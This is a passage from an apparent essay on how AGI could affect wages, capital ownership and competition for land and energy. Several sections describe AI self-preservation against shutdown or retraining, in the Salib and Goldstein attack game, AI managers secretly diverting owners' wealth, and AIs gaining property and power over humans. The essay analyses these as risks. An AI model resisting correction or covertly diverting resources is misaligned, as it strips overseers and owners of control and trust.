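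Barnett notes that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories. The principle shows how to divide work to maximise total output, and it implies that both sides are better off trading than not trading, but it doesn't guarantee that either can live on what it earns. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), which the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok published two weeks before Barnett's essay, relies heavily on the principle, and commenters immediately raised this objection. Tabarrok points out that population growth and global trade have already exposed workers of modest ability to competition from millions of more talented people, and that these workers' incomes rose. That is true, but the more talented people also had to eat, and no employer in 1900 could replace a labourer with a competitor that needed only a few watts of electricity.

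His other main evidence is that workers have received 50–60% of output for 200 years, through repeated waves of mechanization. He attributes the apparent decline since the 1990s to not counting benefits such as health insurance. But the official American series that reached a record low in 2025 does count them, so labor's share looks less stable than it did.

A better defence of the baker is that $10 may buy more than it used to. If machines also build houses and grow food at a tenth of the old cost, upkeep falls from $80 to $8, and the baker is slightly better off than before. Trammell thinks people without training in economics often miss this. They ask who would hire them when a robot does the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and forget that a kilowatt-hour may be worth a great deal in such an economy. In a lecture on the economics of AGI, Korinek gives a reason to doubt that upkeep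 would fall far enough. He expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, and food takes a lot of energy to produce. Whether the baker can cover upkeep therefore depends largely on the prices of land and energy.

### When help costs more than it is worth

The bakery example also assumes that working together takes none of the machine's time. If the machine has to spend six minutes of each hour instructing the baker and checking the loaves, it makes two fewer cakes, which cancels the whole gain from the baker's help. If it has to spend nine minutes, the shop is one cake an hour worse off with the baker than without, even if the baker works for nothing.

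Costs like these are called transaction costs because they come from dealing with someone rather than from the work itself. Textbook accounts of comparative advantage usually omit them. They matter more as the gap in ability widens, since an AI that works a thousand times faster than a person loses a thousand times as much work while it waits for an answer. People already face a mild form of this when it is quicker to do a job than to explain it to a new colleague. In *You are not a horse*, an essay arguing against mass redundancy, the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that a person and an AI working together must produce enough more than the AI alone to justify the person's wage.

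An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts lists this overhead and lower quality among the holes in the comparative-advantage argument. A commenter there replies that human work would be cheap enough to make up for its lower quality. A low wage can make up for poor work that still has some value, but if a person's help makes the result worse, an employer would gain from it only if the worker paid to take part. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to a more hopeful essay by David Oks, adds that even where a person does improve the result, we can't infer from this how many people will find such work or what it will pay.

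### Scarce computing power

The baker could live on the proceeds as long as there was only one machine. The economics writer Noah Smith bases his case for human work on a similar limit in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. Unlike people, AI needs computing power, and however much of it there is, someone has to decide what to use it for.

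In Smith's example, a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value an hour when used for medicine, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour in electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would forgo $1,000 an hour, so the human doctor still treats patients. Many readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society will want more from AI, so the value of AI's best use keeps rising.

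This is right about the opportunity cost but doesn't fully answer the objection. Investors who can earn $2,000 an hour from computing power that costs much less will keep building more until no engineering work worth $2,000 an hour is left. The doctor is then competing with AI that has no better-paid use. Smith recognises that his argument needs something to stop this expansion. He points out that each new generation of chip factory has cost more than the last, with the cost roughly doubling every four years. If energy were the only limit, he writes, demand from AI could raise its price until people could no longer afford fuel or food. In the 2026 version, he says his argument supports some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres may use.

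Scarce computing power may well protect many workers for a while, but it is an unreliable basis for a permanent living. The economics website Econlib argues that chips are near their physical limits. Today's chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts reach the width of an atom, while the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. But density is only one source of savings. Better software does the same work with fewer computations, and factories can make more chips. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

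### Wages that rise before they fall

In Korinek's lecture, the same technology first raises wages and then makes them collapse. To see why, suppose a product requires 100 tasks in equal amounts, and 100 people do them, one task each. Engineers then build 400 machines, each as productive as a person, and teach them one task after another.

When the machines have learned 50 tasks, the 100 people can concentrate on the other 50, with two people on each, and output doubles. The machines have spare capacity, so only the supply of human labor limits output. The people therefore receive all of the gain, and their wages double. At 75 tasks, there are four people on each remaining task, and wages are four times their original level. At 80 tasks, the people and the machines are both fully occupied, and output is five times its original level. Beyond that point, the people have spare time that they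 can only use on tasks machines also do. An additional person is then worth no more than an additional machine, so the wage drops suddenly to its original level.

In one of Korinek's simulations, wages also start to fall at around 80% automation, though he presents this as one possibility under particular assumptions. In his simulations of the whole economy, wages first grow faster than they would without AGI and then plummet. Trammell criticizes a related calculation by Korinek and Suh, which estimated that wages would be low once machines completely replaced people. The result depends on which model parameter is held fixed, and Trammell found no good reason to prefer their choice. This weakens their estimate of how low wages would go, but the rise and sudden drop don't depend on that estimate.

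In the example with 100 tasks, people end up no worse off than when they started. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, without which growth would stall, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else grows. Energy and food production are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. AI eventually performs every bottleneck task, though people may still work alongside it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

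In either case, a worker can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If replacing a therapist takes computing power worth $50 an hour, no therapist can charge $60 for long. Restrepo cites estimates that indicate how much labour's share of income could shrink: 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all the world's computers (a 2023 estimate), and perhaps 10^54 in the far future. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, all the computers in the 2023 estimate could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. At 10^54, the brains of eight billion people would make up less than one part in 10^26 of the total, so labour's share would go to zero even though each worker's wage would not.

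Restrepo then proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as before, they would earn their old wages. If workers in the AI economy earned less than that on average, moving people into the zone would raise total output, and competition would already have moved them there. So average wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the old wages.

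The proof concerns all workers together, so people in some occupations can still lose badly. It also requires that human skill and computing power be the only scarce resources. Restrepo says the argument fails otherwise, because the workers in the zone need land, energy and materials that the AI economy also uses. He expects the damage to be limited, since AI would help to increase the supply of these, and he notes that landowners would gain. Barnett and Restrepo therefore contradict each other much less than their titles suggest. People could always return to the old way of making a living if nothing else were scarce, but they may not be able to afford the land for it if land is scarce enough.

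### Horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. American farms, cities and armies depended on horses in 1910, but by 1960 the US horse population had fallen by 85%. Leontief returned to the comparison in the early 1980s, when US unemployment passed 10%. Unemployment then fell, and most economists stopped taking the comparison seriously.

The earlier history of horses gave reason for optimism about their future. Canals let one horse move about 50 times as much cargo as it could on a road, yet Britain still had work for horses. Railways replaced nearly all the coaches that competed with them directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches a day fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to reach the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The number of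 horses in the US grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920 (Albrecht, 2026, *You are not a horse*).

Early tractors could plough a field but not weed between growing crops. A general-purpose model appeared in 1924, yet even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they also needed stables, vets and much of the farmer's time. Horses kept their comparative advantage, but it didn't help them once their total upkeep cost more than their work was worth.

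The history of working horses shows that a long run of successful adaptation doesn't guarantee the next one, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen to people. A horse's owner takes everything it earns beyond its keep, so it has no savings when its earnings fall. Many people earn far more than they need to survive, and their wages could drop a long way before they went hungry. Owners also decide how many foals to breed, while employers have no such control over the number of people. Much of the decline in horses came from fewer births. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that left American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 6%.

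Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people own property, vote and buy things. None of these differences by itself raises the market value of a person's work. Income from shares or from taxes on machines can replace a wage, but only for as long as people keep their property and votes. Customers protect workers only if they spend their money on human work.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three further reasons for hope. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, while AI may equal 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so people can specialize where the gap is smallest. People, unlike horses, can also use new technology. And people own the AI and will spend some of the proceeds on things that people make. But specializing may not pay enough to live on. If an AI does the work of two economists, a human economist can't earn more than half of what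 the AI costs to run, which covers the economist's upkeep only if the AI costs at least twice that much. Tabarrok concedes that people could produce more and still earn less, if the price of what they make falls faster than their productivity rises, and that higher wages "are not always and everywhere guaranteed".

A paper presented at the Hoover Institution takes the comparison with horses much further, arguing that neither trade nor competition among superintelligent AIs would save people from the same fate. That conclusion depends on AIs controlling resources for themselves. American farmers who bought tractors still controlled their farms, and they kept some horses because they liked them.

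### Where the saved money goes

Albrecht writes that demand for human work would reach zero only if nobody's spending paid for human labour at any stage of production. Even a cup of coffee would have to be made without a human farmer, truck driver or barista. When AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, and he argues that at least part of this money will go to people.

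Suppose AI fully automates 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, where human work accounts for at least 30% of the price. People would then still earn at least 4.5% of all income. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends entirely on the assumed 15% and 30%. Earning more than zero is also not sufficient, because people need enough to live on. If the labour share fell from 60% to 4.5%, output would have to grow more than 13-fold to keep total wages the same. Barnett and colleagues describe a tenfold rise as very conservative, and that would leave total wages a quarter lower. Those wages would also be spread unevenly, and a good deal might go to famous musicians.

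His historical evidence is stronger. Two thirds of American consumer spending now goes to services, where workers receive a larger share of income than in goods industries. One study he cites attributes over 75% of such shifts in spending to people getting richer and wanting different things, rather than to changes in price. Experiments also suggest that exclusivity adds 44% to the value of art by people but only 21% to the value of art by AI. *What will remain for people to do* adds a moral reason to keep people in some jobs. We may insist that a human make decisions such as how long a prison sentence should be, however well a machine could make them.

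Albrecht takes seriously one counterargument from another essay by Trammell, which is that AI will keep inventing new things to spend money on, and each will compete with human services for customers' time and income. The original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market fell from half to below 20% as new drinks appeared, although plenty of people still liked it. Human work's share of spending could shrink in the same way without anyone coming to dislike it. All the evidence that richer people want human services comes from economies where only people could provide them.

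### Work in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the best available measure of how well AI substitutes for people in complete jobs. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

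Such an enormous change in 13 months makes it hard to argue that AI will only do isolated tasks. But the index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet. Korinek estimates that just 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive, and most jobs involve some physical work. A score of 41% also doesn't mean that freelancers' pay has fallen. Clients may order more projects when each costs less, and freelancers may move to projects that AI still fails.

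Employment figures are harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also fit the timing, and the decline began when AI was far less capable than it is now. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) reported the investment firm a16z's argument against predictions of mass job loss, which cites a National Bureau of Economic Research paper that found no meaningful change in total employment from AI so far. Both findings can be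 true, since other jobs may have made up for the missing ones.

The index measures finished projects and the jobs data count jobs, so neither can show whether wages will fall below subsistence, which depends on how pay compares with the price of food, housing and energy. Even a full recovery in jobs would offer little reassurance, because Korinek expects lasting falls in the demand for labour to appear mainly in wages, as people who need an income accept less. Rising wages wouldn't settle the question either, because in his simulations and in the example with 100 tasks, wages reach their highest level just before they drop.

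## Whether owning capital would protect people

People whose work earns less than their upkeep can still support themselves if income from what they own covers it. If the four bakers in the earlier example had jointly owned the machine that replaced them, each would have received $125 of the $500 a day that its owner kept, which is less than their old wage but well above their upkeep of $80. Across a whole economy, too, every machine has an owner, so whatever the machines earn is somebody's income, and production still depends on what those owners want to buy. This is probably the strongest reply to the six-step argument, because it works even if AI takes every job.

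*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, defends the view that owning capital would protect people. It argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, their owners can add computing power quickly, so competition among AIs may push wages down to the cost of running the machines. If AI wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Owners don't need to understand the new economy if they have aligned AI advisers to invest for them.

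The notes also weaken Mowshowitz's reply to Cowen that owners who let their AIs act autonomously will outcompete those who don't. An owner can let an AI make money unsupervised and still own the proceeds. Owners may have to hand over decisions to stay competitive, but it is much less clear why they would have to hand over their property.

However, the reply applies only to people who own capital, and even according to the notes, they would be a small fraction of humanity. The notes predict a severe concentration of wealth. They also include a guess that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

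### Spending and saving

Owners can also lose ground without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose people hold 99% of all wealth and consume 3% of theirs each year, while whoever holds the other 1% reinvests everything. Both earn the same return. After t years, the ratio of people's wealth to the savers' wealth is:

99 × e^(−0.03t)

The two holdings are equal when t = ln(99)/0.03, or about 153 years. After another 153 years, people hold 1% and the savers hold 99%. The return doesn't appear in the formula because it grows both holdings at the same rate.

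The rate of return greatly affects how people live. At a return of 5%, their wealth grows by 2% a year after spending, so by the time their share has fallen to half, they are about 21 times as rich as they were at the start. This is a comfortable form of relative disempowerment. At a return of 2%, their wealth shrinks every year.

People's share also falls this far only because their spending rises with their wealth. If they kept spending the same amount as in the first year, and the return were 5%, their share would never drop below about 97.5%. Merely staying alive therefore doesn't cause much dilution, unless the price of food and land rises as fast as the economy grows. (At a return of 2%, the same fixed spending would use up everything they own in about 55 years.)

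If a government took half of the savers' 5% return and gave it to people, who saved it, people's share would settle at about 83%. At any return above 6%, the taxed savers' wealth wouldn't grow faster than people's. This assumes that some government keeps collecting the tax, which is a political question.

### Who owns the shares

The example treats people as a single owner, but they own very different amounts. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites figures showing that the wealthiest 1% of US households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. If all income came from these shares, households in the bottom half would receive on average a fiftieth of the mean income. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before they reached today's average income, although they could feed themselves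 long before that. The 42% of Americans who owned no shares in 2022 would receive nothing, however much the economy grew.

Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think it is close to the worst asset to hold during automation, because an ordinary house plays no part in making chips, robots or energy. Land might eventually become much more valuable, but a typical house comes with very little of it. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house does provide shelter, which is a large part of anyone's living costs, but its owner still needs money for food.

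Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that these proportions would stay fixed, because everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return, and nobody could get rich by working or starting a business. Trammell and Patel expect a worse outcome, in which inequality grows. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated more tools, such as hammers, there were too few workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose. They expect robots that can work without people to remove this check on inequality.

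Nearly everything would then go to those who start out richest, save the most, and take the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth. The rich would probably also keep earning higher returns than other investors, since the fastest-growing firms are often private and open only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global, progressive tax on capital, but they also suggest making large savers spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American foundations already must. In the dilution example, requiring everyone to spend 3% would keep the shares at 99% and 1% indefinitely. They add that poorer people might need a *maximum* spending rate, to keep them from using up assets that they and their heirs will have to live on forever.

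Extreme inequality could slow the dilution of humans' share of capital. A dynasty that started with 99% of all wealth and spent only a ten-thousandth of its fortune each year could stay ahead of the savers for more than 40,000 years. Humans as a group might therefore keep most of the world's capital because a few thrifty families own it, but most individuals would own nothing and get little protection from it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* objects to such a society as static, with a locked-in ruling caste, and warns that powerful people would have less incentive to care about everyone else.

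### Lords and industrialists

Before the Industrial Revolution, England's aristocracy lived on what it owned. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Duvenaud said that aristocrats had land and political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. As far as he understood, they even ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

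Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) tries to explain why landowners lost ground to industrialists and why something similar could happen again. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories, mines and railways. A landlord could in theory have sold his fields and bought a piece of everything new, as an index fund does, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't buy into, because a successful mill owner could start with a small loan and build each new mill from the profits of the last.

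Landlords also lost an advantage in bargaining. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took almost all of the tenant's surplus. They knew far less than the industrialist about what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept profits they didn't know to charge for. Millidge expects independent AIs to keep some of the gains from their dealings with human investors for the same reason. Even small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they are down to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents usually capture less than half of new value. If they lost half their share each round, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds.

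Many English landowners profited from industrialization through coal under their fields, urban ground rents and canals. Farm rents did not fall sharply until the late 1870s, about a century after industrialization began, when cheap grain arrived from North America. In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who survived and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Both have a point, but neither group's history shows that owners starve when a new kind of capital overtakes theirs. Millidge doesn't claim that they do. He thinks people would probably live much better than now while their share of the economy shrank towards zero, and that their long-term survival depends on how fiercely AIs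 compete and whether they want the same resources.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that nobody owned the industrialists. They kept the money they made by outcompeting aristocrats, whereas the money an AI makes by outcompeting one investor may go to another investor who owns it. Trammell and Patel argue that fortunes used to change hands because new entrepreneurs overtook old money, and they expect this to stop "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". A reader of Millidge's essay similarly argued that, for the comparison to fit well-aligned AI, aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital would also need to have had that percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

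In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, someone who appears to be a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with Millidge that by default the human share of capital goes to roughly zero. The two essays agree about compounding but disagree about whether humans will own the new wealth, which depends on whether AIs work for their owners or for themselves. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AIs that work for themselves. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people and gradual increases in autonomy, and thinks they are probably inevitable in the long run. If he is right about the incentive, ordinary competition is a weaker cause of dilution than his title implies.

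Duvenaud's point about access to new firms holds up better, because it applies even if all AIs are obedient. He gave the example of an ordinary person who wanted to invest in AI but couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI. This can change when firms go public. By November 2026, Anthropic had filed an amended registration statement for a share offering. But early investors have often made much of the gain before the public can buy.

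### Managers nobody can check

Most shareholders have never had much say in the companies they own. Millidge argues that a company's managers know far more about it, and care more about it, than an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies. AI managers would widen this gap by working faster than shareholders could follow, in industries they didn't understand.

In the dilution example, an unnoticed diversion of 1% a year would threaten owners much more than a rival who saves everything. Suppose the AIs that manage people's wealth divert 1% of it each year to purposes of their own and reinvest it, while people still consume 3%. The two sides would then have equal wealth after about 39 years instead of 153. Whether the other side starts with 1% of all wealth or nothing makes almost no difference, because the diverted money soon exceeds that initial 1%.

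This failure requires at least mild misalignment, because the managers must want something other than what the owners want. Owners could also hire other AIs as auditors, which is roughly how investors protect themselves today. That would work if the auditors were honest and as capable as the managers. Duvenaud considers good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that everyone will get it. Governments might keep the fully loyal systems for themselves and allow the public only restricted versions.

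### Property without power

Owning capital would protect people only if others respected their ownership. Duvenaud imagines a small group of "legacy humans" who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but who don't produce anything in it or decide what it does. He compares them to an absolute monarch who becomes a figurehead. The people and machines in charge might come to see the owners' comfort as a selfish waste, and he isn't sure the owners' property rights would survive that.

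He also admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep some small rent forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the account. This is a large concession, because if the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of its output would equal everything the world produces now. People would go hungry in such an economy only if they lost almost all of their property or if the things they need became vastly more expensive.

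They might lose it if AIs gain legal personhood. In the same interview, Wiblin suggested that the law can't go on denying AIs property if they become the most productive, intelligent and charismatic beings around, and some of them campaign for rights. Duvenaud agreed that the arrangement looks very unstable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no competitive pressure that pushes directly towards AI ownership, but describes how cultural change could lead to it. People could grow fond of their AIs and come to accept that the AIs may spend part of the economy's output as they like. Those who object would keep their own shares but become a shrinking minority.

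### Contracts with machines

Some writers would give AIs property on purpose, because they think it would make human property safer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. They are mainly worried about misaligned AGI. Under present law, a company that discovers its AI has somewhat different goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. Each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, as these illustrative payoffs show:

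| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine in exchange for some computing power. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack, so both prefer peace.

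Whether peace is the better choice depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very light. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, which is too little to make peace the better choice. With one trade a day, peace is better if both sides discount the future by less than about 20% a year. With one trade a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year.

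The trades also have to remain valuable. An AI that expects fewer than 1,667 more of them does better by attacking, and humans who foresee this have reason to attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. They argue that comparative advantage could keep human work worth buying for a long time, but the gains from such trade can become tiny, as in the example of the baker's $10 a day. If each trade is worth 0.3 instead of 3, the two sides must expect ten times as many trades for cooperation to be the better choice.

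Guive Assadi's proposal in *The case for AI property rights* is meant to work without human labour. He told the podcast AXRP that it lets humans be "pure rentiers", who live entirely on what they own. He argues that AIs with property would leave them alone because taking one group's property makes everyone else's less secure. For example, the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He adds that companies would have a commercial reason to solve alignment, since an AI entitled to its own wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to.

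History partly supports this. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign traders couldn't recover loans to the prisoners and became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants. But those victims were at the centre of a trading network, and people who only collect dividends might be much easier to exclude. The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s, yet property rights among white Americans remained secure. Assadi argues that the policy hurt the United States by making other tribes distrust its offers. Even so, the case shows that a society can exclude one group from its property rules while keeping them for everyone else.

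He acknowledges that the argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to need no partners, if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules, or if they settle on a rule that only AIs can own things. He puts the chance of an explosive, software-driven takeoff at 5–10%. He expects AIs' property to become more entangled with ours the more slowly AI develops.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that people's capital would be safe from seizure. An AI that earns wages, spends little and invests the rest can overtake human owners without breaking any law, and giving AIs property rights would create the kind of saver described in the dilution example. Under *AI rights for human safety*, a forum post about the article, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends largely on whether humans keep an absolute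 or comparative advantage in producing some goods. Such an advantage would do little to protect people who live on dividends. Competition among AIs may protect them better, because if it pushes AI wages down to the cost of upkeep, AIs will have nothing to save. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AGIs would also improve economic outcomes. If so, people could become richer in absolute terms even as their share of total wealth fell.

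Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose in *How to Count AIs* that AIs run "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which could own property, make contracts and be sued, but would have to be owned by identifiable humans. A public registry would list the owners, and each A-corp would approve its actions with a secure digital certificate, so that courts could tell which AIs were responsible for what. The main purpose is accountability, but mandatory human ownership would also mean that an A-corp's profits legally belong to humans.

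Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that successful A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They answer that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and without A-corps might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This might reduce output less than taxing people does, since AIs may not have leisure as an alternative to work. Voters could also limit how large an A-corp may grow.

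Legal ownership alone doesn't determine how much human owners would keep. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner whose AI managers had their own goals could take everything out as dividends and close the firm. An owner who wanted good work from them might instead pay them "salaries", meaning permission to use some of the firm's assets for their own goals. If every owner paid 1% of assets a year and the AIs reinvested it, the human share would fall as fast as if managers secretly diverted the same amount. The owners would know the rate and could refuse to raise it, but any owner who paid less might lose the best managers to a rival.

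## Competition between people and machines for land and energy

People who owned capital would eat well on a small share of a vastly larger economy, unless food and land prices rose as fast as the economy grew. Machines may make most goods very cheap, but they can't make more land, and they use a lot of energy.

When machines make something cheap, people spend more of their money on things that are still hard to produce. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) illustrates this with corn. Combine harvesters helped bring the farm price down to about 10 cents a pound, yet a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, largely because people still drive the trucks and stock the shelves. That work keeps people employed, but if machines can do it too, the things that stay expensive will be those whose supply nobody can increase, such as land and mineral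 deposits. Energy is an intermediate case, because companies can build more power stations but that takes time.

Land and energy go to the highest bidder, who need not intend any harm. A farmer might sell a field to a data-centre company because it offers twice what another farmer would. The people who ate the food grown there then pay slightly more, because fewer fields supply them. Enough sales like this could make food unaffordable for anyone whose income hasn't kept up with prices.

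### A household budget over 35 years

Suppose a household has an income of $100 a day and spends $10 of it on necessities. Its income grows by 3% a year, the price of necessities grows by 10%, and it goes on buying the same amount. After t years, necessities take this share of its income:

0.10 × (1.10 / 1.03)^t

| Year | Daily income | Cost of necessities | Left over | Share spent on necessities |
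|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $10 | $90 | 10% |
| 15 | $156 | $42 | $114 | 27% |
| 25 | $209 | $108 | $101 | 52% |
| 35 | $281 | $281 | $0 | 100% |

The money left over grows for about 17 years and stays above its starting level for about 27. In year 20, 15 years before ruin, the household's income is higher than ever and it has more to spend on everything else than at the start, so it has little reason to see a problem.

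The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the price rose by 4% a year instead of 10%, necessities would take nearly 240 years to absorb the whole income. The result also depends on how much of the price comes from land and energy. If these make up a tenth of the cost of necessities, and automation reduces the other nine tenths to almost nothing, the household can afford necessities for 70 years instead of 35. The corn chip example suggests that this case is more realistic for food, at least in rich countries.

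The result reverses if the household owns the land that supplies its necessities. The rent on that land starts at $10 a day and rises by 10% a year, as fast as the bill for necessities, so the two always cancel out and the household can spend its whole $100 on other things. A household with twice as much land as it needs gains from the scarcity. Owning half as much as it needs only delays the point at which the household can no longer afford its necessities, from about 35 years to about 46.

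People can also lose their land before they lose their work. AI Frontiers gives the example of England, where decades of enclosure, the transfer of common land to large landowners, left many farm workers with only their wages. Threshing machines then took away much of their winter work, and in 1830 they rioted. Enclosure was a political decision rather than the result of rising prices, but it shows how much more dangerous machines are to people who no longer have land of their own.

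### What machines can afford to pay

Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz have examined how machines might outbid people. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarizes their two scenarios. In one, the richest people enhance themselves with technology until they are practically a separate species. In the other, machines act on their own behalf. In both, the more productive group gets a growing share of scarce resources, and most ordinary people fall below subsistence.

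Korinek and Stiglitz trace this to a difference in how people and machines turn resources into more of themselves. The food and space needed to raise a child change very slowly, while the energy and materials needed for a given amount of computing keep falling. An acre can therefore support more machine work every year but hardly any more people, so the most anyone could profitably pay to put machines on it keeps rising.

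At first this does people little harm, because machines mostly need things like silicon, which people don't need for food or housing, and people gain a lot from trading with them. Competition for land and energy comes later. Workers can then lose out even if their wages keep pace with the price of manufactured goods, because they also have to pay for housing. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's examples, rich owners take the homes near the centre of a city, and workers move to the edge and spend longer commuting. They also think the human population could shrink without starvation, if more and more couples decide they can't afford the space and schooling they would want for their children.

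Their remedy uses the same reversal as the household example. People already own land and other scarce resources, so a law against selling these to machines would let people keep using them however high the price rose, in a kind of human reservation. Without such a law, machines would make tempting offers for the land because they could earn more from it than people do. Energy would need a different rule, such as a permanent right to a yearly supply, because people use it up. The reservation would not help people who don't already own land. It would also work only if machines much more capable than people continued to respect human property.

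### Minds that can be copied

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that wages could fall to the cost of a machine's upkeep even without a shortage of land. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they learn to design an equally capable AI from scratch. He called such a copy an upload. An upload who works as a contract lawyer might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and a lender would pay for the new hardware in return for part of the copy's wages. If even a few lawyers agreed, copying would continue until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, and a large fraction would be copies of one person.

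Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would have to cover renting and running the hardware, each copy's share of the training cost, and a small premium to make two copies compete for the job. If the hardware costs $5 a day and a $100,000 training cost is spread over 10,000 copies, each copy has to earn only $10 over its whole career to cover its training. The baker in the earlier example, whose upkeep is $80 a day, could not live on a wage that low.

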